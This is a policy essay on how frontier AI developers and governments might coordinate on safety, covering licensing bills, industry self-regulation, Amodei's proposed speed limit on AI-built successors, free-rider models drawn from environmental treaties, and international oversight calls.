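| **FRONTIER Act** (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | A new agency would have to judge every such model in time |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

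Trahan had already worked with Jay Obernolte on a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the draft circulated in June, a day or so after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and the same week OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules.

Whether a licence is worth requiring depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose that delaying a model by a month loses developers and users 1 unit of value, that one model in 100 is dangerous, and that a month's examination catches half of the dangerous ones. If a dangerous model does 500 units of harm, each examination prevents 2.5 units on average, which justifies the delay. If it does 100 units of harm, each examination prevents only 0.5, which doesn't. This favours licensing only the most powerful models, which are also the ones the government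 has the least expertise in.

The government can already stop a model without a licensing law, as it did when it froze Anthropic's models in June. But under a licensing law, developers would at least know what they have to prove, and to whom.

The most a government could do is merge the leading developers into a single public project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI, though its aim was to win the race. In the payoff table, a single owner of A and B would get 6 if both were careful, 5 if one cut corners and 2 if both did, so it would choose care without needing trust, contracts or fines. It could also order a pause and check its own records to see whether staff had obeyed.

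But a merged project, like a pause that every developer joined, would leave no comparable outsider to check its claims. Mistakes would also spread further because everyone would use the same methods. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded against merging, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. Their conclusion seems right if the alternative is several developers under effective rules, but less clearly so if it is an unrestrained race.

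### Acting before the law does

Governments can influence companies without passing a law. A credible threat that the state will otherwise impose rules can lead companies to cooperate voluntarily, an effect political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied environmental agreements in Europe's paper and plastics industries and found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies to regulate themselves.

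The threat of a law will lead companies to regulate themselves only if they believe the threat and think self-regulation will make the law less likely. If self-regulation costs a company 10 and a law would cost it 30, self-regulation pays only when it lowers the chance of a law by more than 33 percentage points.

| Chance of a law without self-regulation | Chance with it | Expected saving | Worth 10? |
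|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 12 | Yes |
| 20% | 0% | 6 | No |
| 90% | 80% | 3 | No |

The middle row describes a weak threat. In the bottom row, the government will probably legislate whatever the companies do, so they may as well wait. Even in the top row, a government that drops its threat once the companies have organised themselves also removes their reason to continue.

The history of the planned Standards Authority fits this quite well. Its three founders began meeting in the same month that Hassabis proposed a federally backed watchdog. After the draft order failed, they carried on, but their plan had no compulsory tests and no reported role in a slowdown. So the prospect of a federal order probably prompted the companies to organise, and its failure reduced what they were willing to agree to. Hassabis and Amodei also had their own reasons for wanting common rules, so this isn't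 a clean test.

The accord includes a mild threat of legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as leaving open the possibility of tougher federal rules. But on the day he signed the accord, Trump also promised never to "stifle" the technology, which made the threat less credible.

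The threat of federal legislation grew in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. They take control in January (Parekh 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*). The companies agreed to their deadlines a month after the election, but the timing may be a coincidence, since the task force had only just started work. Trump can still veto any bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. State laws and lawsuits give developers more immediate reasons to act responsibly.

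### Amodei asks for a law

At the end of November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation based on five principles:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Developers would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as in his September plan.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.
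- Government and industry would govern the overall pace of the frontier.

He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

The most original part is the speed limit, which would require a developer to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

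A developer whose models each need 90 days to produce a successor could complete about 4.1 generations a year with no wait, 3.5 with a 14-day wait, 2.4 with a 60-day wait and 2 with a 90-day wait. The reduction would be smaller if staff or older models could do useful work during the wait.

The gap between 14 days and 60 is a fair indication of how far Anthropic thinks it can go alone. It is doing more than the payoff table would predict, and investors didn't seem to mind, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. But it is asking for a law to get the rest, as the Chicago model of the race would predict.

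Amodei also argues that good practice can spread without a law, through what he calls a "race to the top". When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies why. He says that after a few of these conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that attract researchers. A limit on the speed of AI development is less likely to spread this way, because many researchers want to work where progress is fastest.

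Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writing about the first essay, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A speed limit that applies equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's lead, which is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules. Amodei's request for legislation at least allows that.

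### The case for leaving the law alone

Vice President Vance made clear on the day of the accord that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). One reason is competition with China. Trump described the race as having a winner and a loser and no second place, and saw little point in restraint while America was ahead.

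Another reason is that rules go out of date. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force. The Carnegie report partly agrees, because acting too early can entrench policies that don't work, but it warns that waiting can expose the public to serious harm.

Trump added that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into" them. This objection is odd because he had just asked six companies to hire outside auditors.

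Opponents of new rules can also point to existing laws. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face, partly under a California law against computer fraud. Courts can adapt old principles to new facts without a new agency. But they act only after the harm, and Anthropic told investors that it wasn't clear which laws would apply to harm its models cause. Liability is little help to a company deciding how much to spend on safeguards if the company can't estimate it.

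These arguments are stronger against some rules than others. A law that listed particular tests would probably be out of date before it took effect, and American developers could lose part of their lead under a legal limit on pace if Chinese developers ignored it. Neither objection applies to a rule requiring developers to tell a system's owner when one of their agents has broken into it. That rule doesn't depend on how the model works, and obeying it wouldn't slow anyone's research.

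## What happens when some developers stay outside?

An American law can't force a Chinese company to slow down, and a voluntary agreement binds only the companies that sign it. Those that don't sign are what economists call free riders, because they benefit from the members' work to make AI safer without contributing to it.

The economist Scott Barrett studied free riding on environmental treaties, which no court can force countries to keep. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he asked how many countries would sign such a treaty if each acted in its own interest. A later version of his model, in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), is simple enough to work out by hand.

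### Why only three of six companies join

Suppose six AI developers are considering a safety practice. Each company that adopts it loses 5, and each adoption gives all six companies, including the adopter, a benefit of 2. No company would adopt it alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If *k* companies adopt it, each adopter gets 2*k* − 5 and each outsider gets 2*k*.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
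|---|---|---|
| **2** | −1 | 4 |
| **3** | 1 | 6 |
| **4** | 3 | 8 |
| **5** | 5 | 10 |
| **6** | 7 | No outsiders |

An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Three members is the only stable size here. If one of the three left, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop and everybody would get 0. The company that left would therefore get 0 instead of 1, so it stays in. An outsider that joined the three would get 3 instead of 6, so it stays out.

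If all six joined, each would get 7, more than any of the three members gets. But any of them could then leave and get 10, because the remaining five would still get 5 each and have no reason to stop cooperating. With three members, the total gain is 21, half of the 42 that six would produce.

The model assumes that every member keeps its promises, so better inspections wouldn't persuade a fourth company to join. This is awkward for AI policy because much of the discussion there is about catching cheats.

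Barrett also found that agreements attract the fewest members when there is most to gain. In the table below, the cost stays at 5 while the value of each adoption to every company varies.

| Value of each adoption to every company | Stable number of members | Total gain at that size | Total gain if all six join |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **2** | 3 | 21 | 42 |
| **4** | 2 | 38 | 114 |

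When the practice is more valuable, a smaller group of developers can benefit from adopting it even if no one else does, so the others can safely leave the work to that group.

The companies could try to get around this by declaring that the agreement will take effect only if all six sign. If everyone believed it, each would sign, because refusing would mean getting 0 instead of 7. But once five had signed, they would get 5 each by going ahead without the sixth and nothing by waiting, so the sixth could refuse and expect them to go ahead anyway. Anthropic's offer to slow down if its close rivals verifiably do the same sets a similar condition. It is more believable than the one in the example, because a company that slows down alone may lose more than it gains.

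Barrett warned against applying the model carelessly to companies, which can often enforce their agreements in court. A contract could stop a member from leaving early but couldn't make an outsider sign. The model also treats all six companies as identical and can't predict which three will join. Each would rather be one of the three that stay out, so all six could put off joining for a long time.

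### Paying companies to join, or punishing them for staying out

A company that joins the agreement bears a cost of 5 and gains 2 from its own adoption, so its net cost is 3. A penalty of more than 3 on every outsider would therefore make all six join. So would a benefit of more than 3 that only members receive, or a penalty of 2 combined with a benefit of 2.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) reached a similar conclusion about climate agreements. Without sanctions on outsiders, only coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, but small trade penalties could hold a large coalition together.

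The best-known treaty with such a penalty is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. It bans members from trading the chemicals it covers with countries that haven't signed, and its fund helps poorer countries comply. Nearly every country has joined. But FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a 1988 American estimate that phasing out the chemicals would gain the United States about $1.4 trillion and cost it only $21 billion, even if no other country did the same. The treaty may therefore have succeeded partly because its biggest members had little reason to free ride.

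The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 is a better example of countries restraining themselves. Russia and the United States controlled the breeding grounds, while Canadian and Japanese hunters had nearly wiped out the seals by killing them at sea. The treaty banned hunting at sea and gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins in return. Any member could search another's ships, and if the members couldn't settle a violation, any of them could end the whole treaty. It worked with four members because those four did most of the damage.

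AI developers have few ways to penalize a developer that stays outside. If they agreed to cut off a rival, they would risk an antitrust claim. Customers and insurers could insist on membership, though, and governments could refuse to buy from outsiders. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it can't use the threat of those restrictions to get Chinese developers to join. It could offer to relax the restrictions if they joined, but more chips would also help them catch up.

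The Frontier Model Forum does reserve its warnings about threats for members. Withholding them would be a poor way to punish developers that stay outside, because it would leave those developers' users exposed to known attacks. The warnings are also probably worth much less to a company than a lead of several months over its rivals. The Forum would therefore lose little bargaining power by sharing them with more developers, as it plans to do, and could protect more people.

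### Who is outside what

In 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. This agreement has a much wider membership than the newer ones.

| | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | White House accord |
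|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google, OpenAI, Anthropic** | In | In | Founders | In |
| **Meta** | In | In | Not expected in the first round | In |
| **Amazon, Microsoft** | In | In | Undecided | Out |
| **xAI** | In | Out | Undecided | In |
| **Mistral (France)** | In | Out | Undecided | Out |
| **DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (China)** | Out | Out | No announced role | Out |

Meta's absence from the planned Authority reflects a disagreement about whether labs need to coordinate. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry standards body. *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he said in September that he saw no need for "some kind of industry-wide coordination" and that each lab should take whatever time it needs to fix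 its own problems. His approach is reasonable for faults that mostly hurt the company responsible, but it doesn't work for the practice in the example, which every company would like the others to adopt and none would adopt alone.

李 reports that the Authority's rules could later cover Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if their models become capable enough. Some critics fear that open-weight developers will have little say in the benchmarks that determine whether the rules apply to them.

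The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers with a track record of safety and a clear intention to contribute, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). This makes it easier for members to trust each other with secrets, but it also excludes careless developers, whose behaviour most needs to change.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies have made safety promises too, mostly to Chinese organisations. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them and be open about what the models can do. The commitments didn't set a level of danger at which a company had to stop. Zhipu AI had already signed the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

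In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed framework for frontier risks, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should never cross. The framework is much like those of the American developers, but it doesn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek because it comes from a research institute.

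China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the American and British AI institutes, in February 2025. Senior Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, have met since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety and have jointly called for red lines.

These contacts could help the two sides agree on what is dangerous, but they are mostly between scientists and officials. No publicly known channel lets a Chinese developer warn OpenAI about a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum is unlikely to become one soon, because its members have been using it to catch Chinese companies copying their models.

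### Which tasks can survive without everyone

Outsiders do far more damage to some of the five safety tasks than to others.

| Task | If a close rival stays outside |
|---|---|
| **Sharing threats and weaknesses** | Members still get most of the benefit, although attackers can switch to the outsider's model |
| **Common tests and thresholds** | Members can compare their models with each other but not with the outsider's |
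| **Incident reporting** | Members still learn from each other's accidents but may never hear about the outsider's |
| **Outside auditing** | Each audit still covers the company that agreed to it |
| **Pacing** | The outsider catches up, and members have to speed up or fall behind |

Two companies that exchange warnings both benefit, and they can exclude a third that contributes nothing, so Barrett's problem doesn't arise. The public benefits less, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one model that will give it. Open-weight models are a particular problem because a developer can fix a weakness in its next version but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

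Pacing depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated at the beginning of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the leading American models. In December, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

The members of a pacing agreement can't delay the frontier by more than their lead over an outsider that continues at full speed. Suppose they have a seven-month lead and cut their speed by half. The outsider gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 14 months. In that time the members have made seven months' worth of progress, so the agreement has delayed the frontier by seven months. If they stop completely, the outsider catches up after seven months, and the delay is again seven months.

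Dario Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but on these numbers the American developers can't get that by themselves. They might gain more time if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because a slowdown at the frontier would then slow the Chinese developers too. But it would be risky to rely on that when nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's performance came from copying.

By the same calculation, a developer three years behind wouldn't limit a two-year delay, so a pacing agreement can safely leave it out and include only the companies close to the frontier. There are perhaps a dozen of these, nearly all in the United States and China. Pacing is therefore more like the fur seal treaty than a climate agreement, because it needs few participants. But the two countries trust each other far less than a treaty with mutual inspections would require.

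### Twenty-one countries, without the two that matter most

On 21 September 2026, just before the UN General Assembly's main debate, a group of national leaders called for international oversight of frontier AI. The original list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) had 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day the list had 21 countries, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

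The leaders asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify that countries follow them, and call governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

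The United States and China didn't sign the statement, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports. The signatories therefore govern almost none of the companies they want to control. They do have some power over those companies, because the EU is a huge market and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the signatories don't threaten to use this power in the statement, so outsiders have no new reason to join.

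In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, welcomed the calls at the UN for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

### Start small or wait for everyone?

At a UN Security Council meeting two days later, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for countries to assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Barrett's model suggests that the ban could attract nearly every country, because few governments would give up much by signing it. More governments would give up a lot by agreeing to limit the pace of development.

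Older treaties show the same pattern. FAO describes a plant protection convention that required its 81 signatories to do little more than set up a national office and issue standard certificates. Fisheries agreements have done better at joint research than at limiting catches. A worldwide AI agreement that starts with common definitions of incidents, as Bengio proposed at the same meeting, would probably work, but its success would be weak evidence that the members could agree to slow down.

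Alternatively, a few companies or countries could accept strict rules first and bring in others later. *A well-timed shift from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation*, a modelling study from 2021, found that this order worked better than using only local agreements, only global ones or both at once. Local agreements supported the first countries to act, and a global agreement then drew in the rest.

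Latecomers may not need to do as much as the founders. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) models a climate policy in which the United States and the EU form a top tier, and other countries face tariffs unless they charge a fixed fraction of the top tier's carbon price. The top tier has a reason to raise its price, because doing so also raises the price others must charge to avoid tariffs. In the model, emissions fall four and a half times as much as they would without coordination.

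Partial restraint by a rival would help with pacing too. In the earlier example, suppose the outsider agrees to slow to three-quarters of its normal speed while the members work at half speed. It would then need 28 months to catch up, and the agreement would delay the frontier by 14 months instead of seven. A Chinese developer might accept this more readily than an equal slowdown because it would still be closing the gap, but the American companies might refuse for the same reason.

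An agreement with few members should also expire soon. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* confirms that few countries join a climate treaty that specifies everything, but shows that many more may join one that limits emissions and lets each country decide how much to invest in clean technology. If an important country stays away, the others sign only a brief agreement and wait for it to return. Brief agreements discourage investment, because a country with better technology can expect to be asked for deeper cuts in the next round. The lower investment hurts every country, including the absent one, which therefore has a reason to join. Unlike a refusal to start without everyone, the threat of a brief agreement is believable, because the members would rather wait a short time than commit for years to a weaker deal.

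AI developers could copy part of this by agreeing on limits for one generation of models at a time and renegotiating before the next. Members could then revise the limits if an outsider caught up, and Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer would have a regular opportunity to join. The threat is less certain to work, because an outsider that expects to overtake the members may be happy for their agreement to expire.
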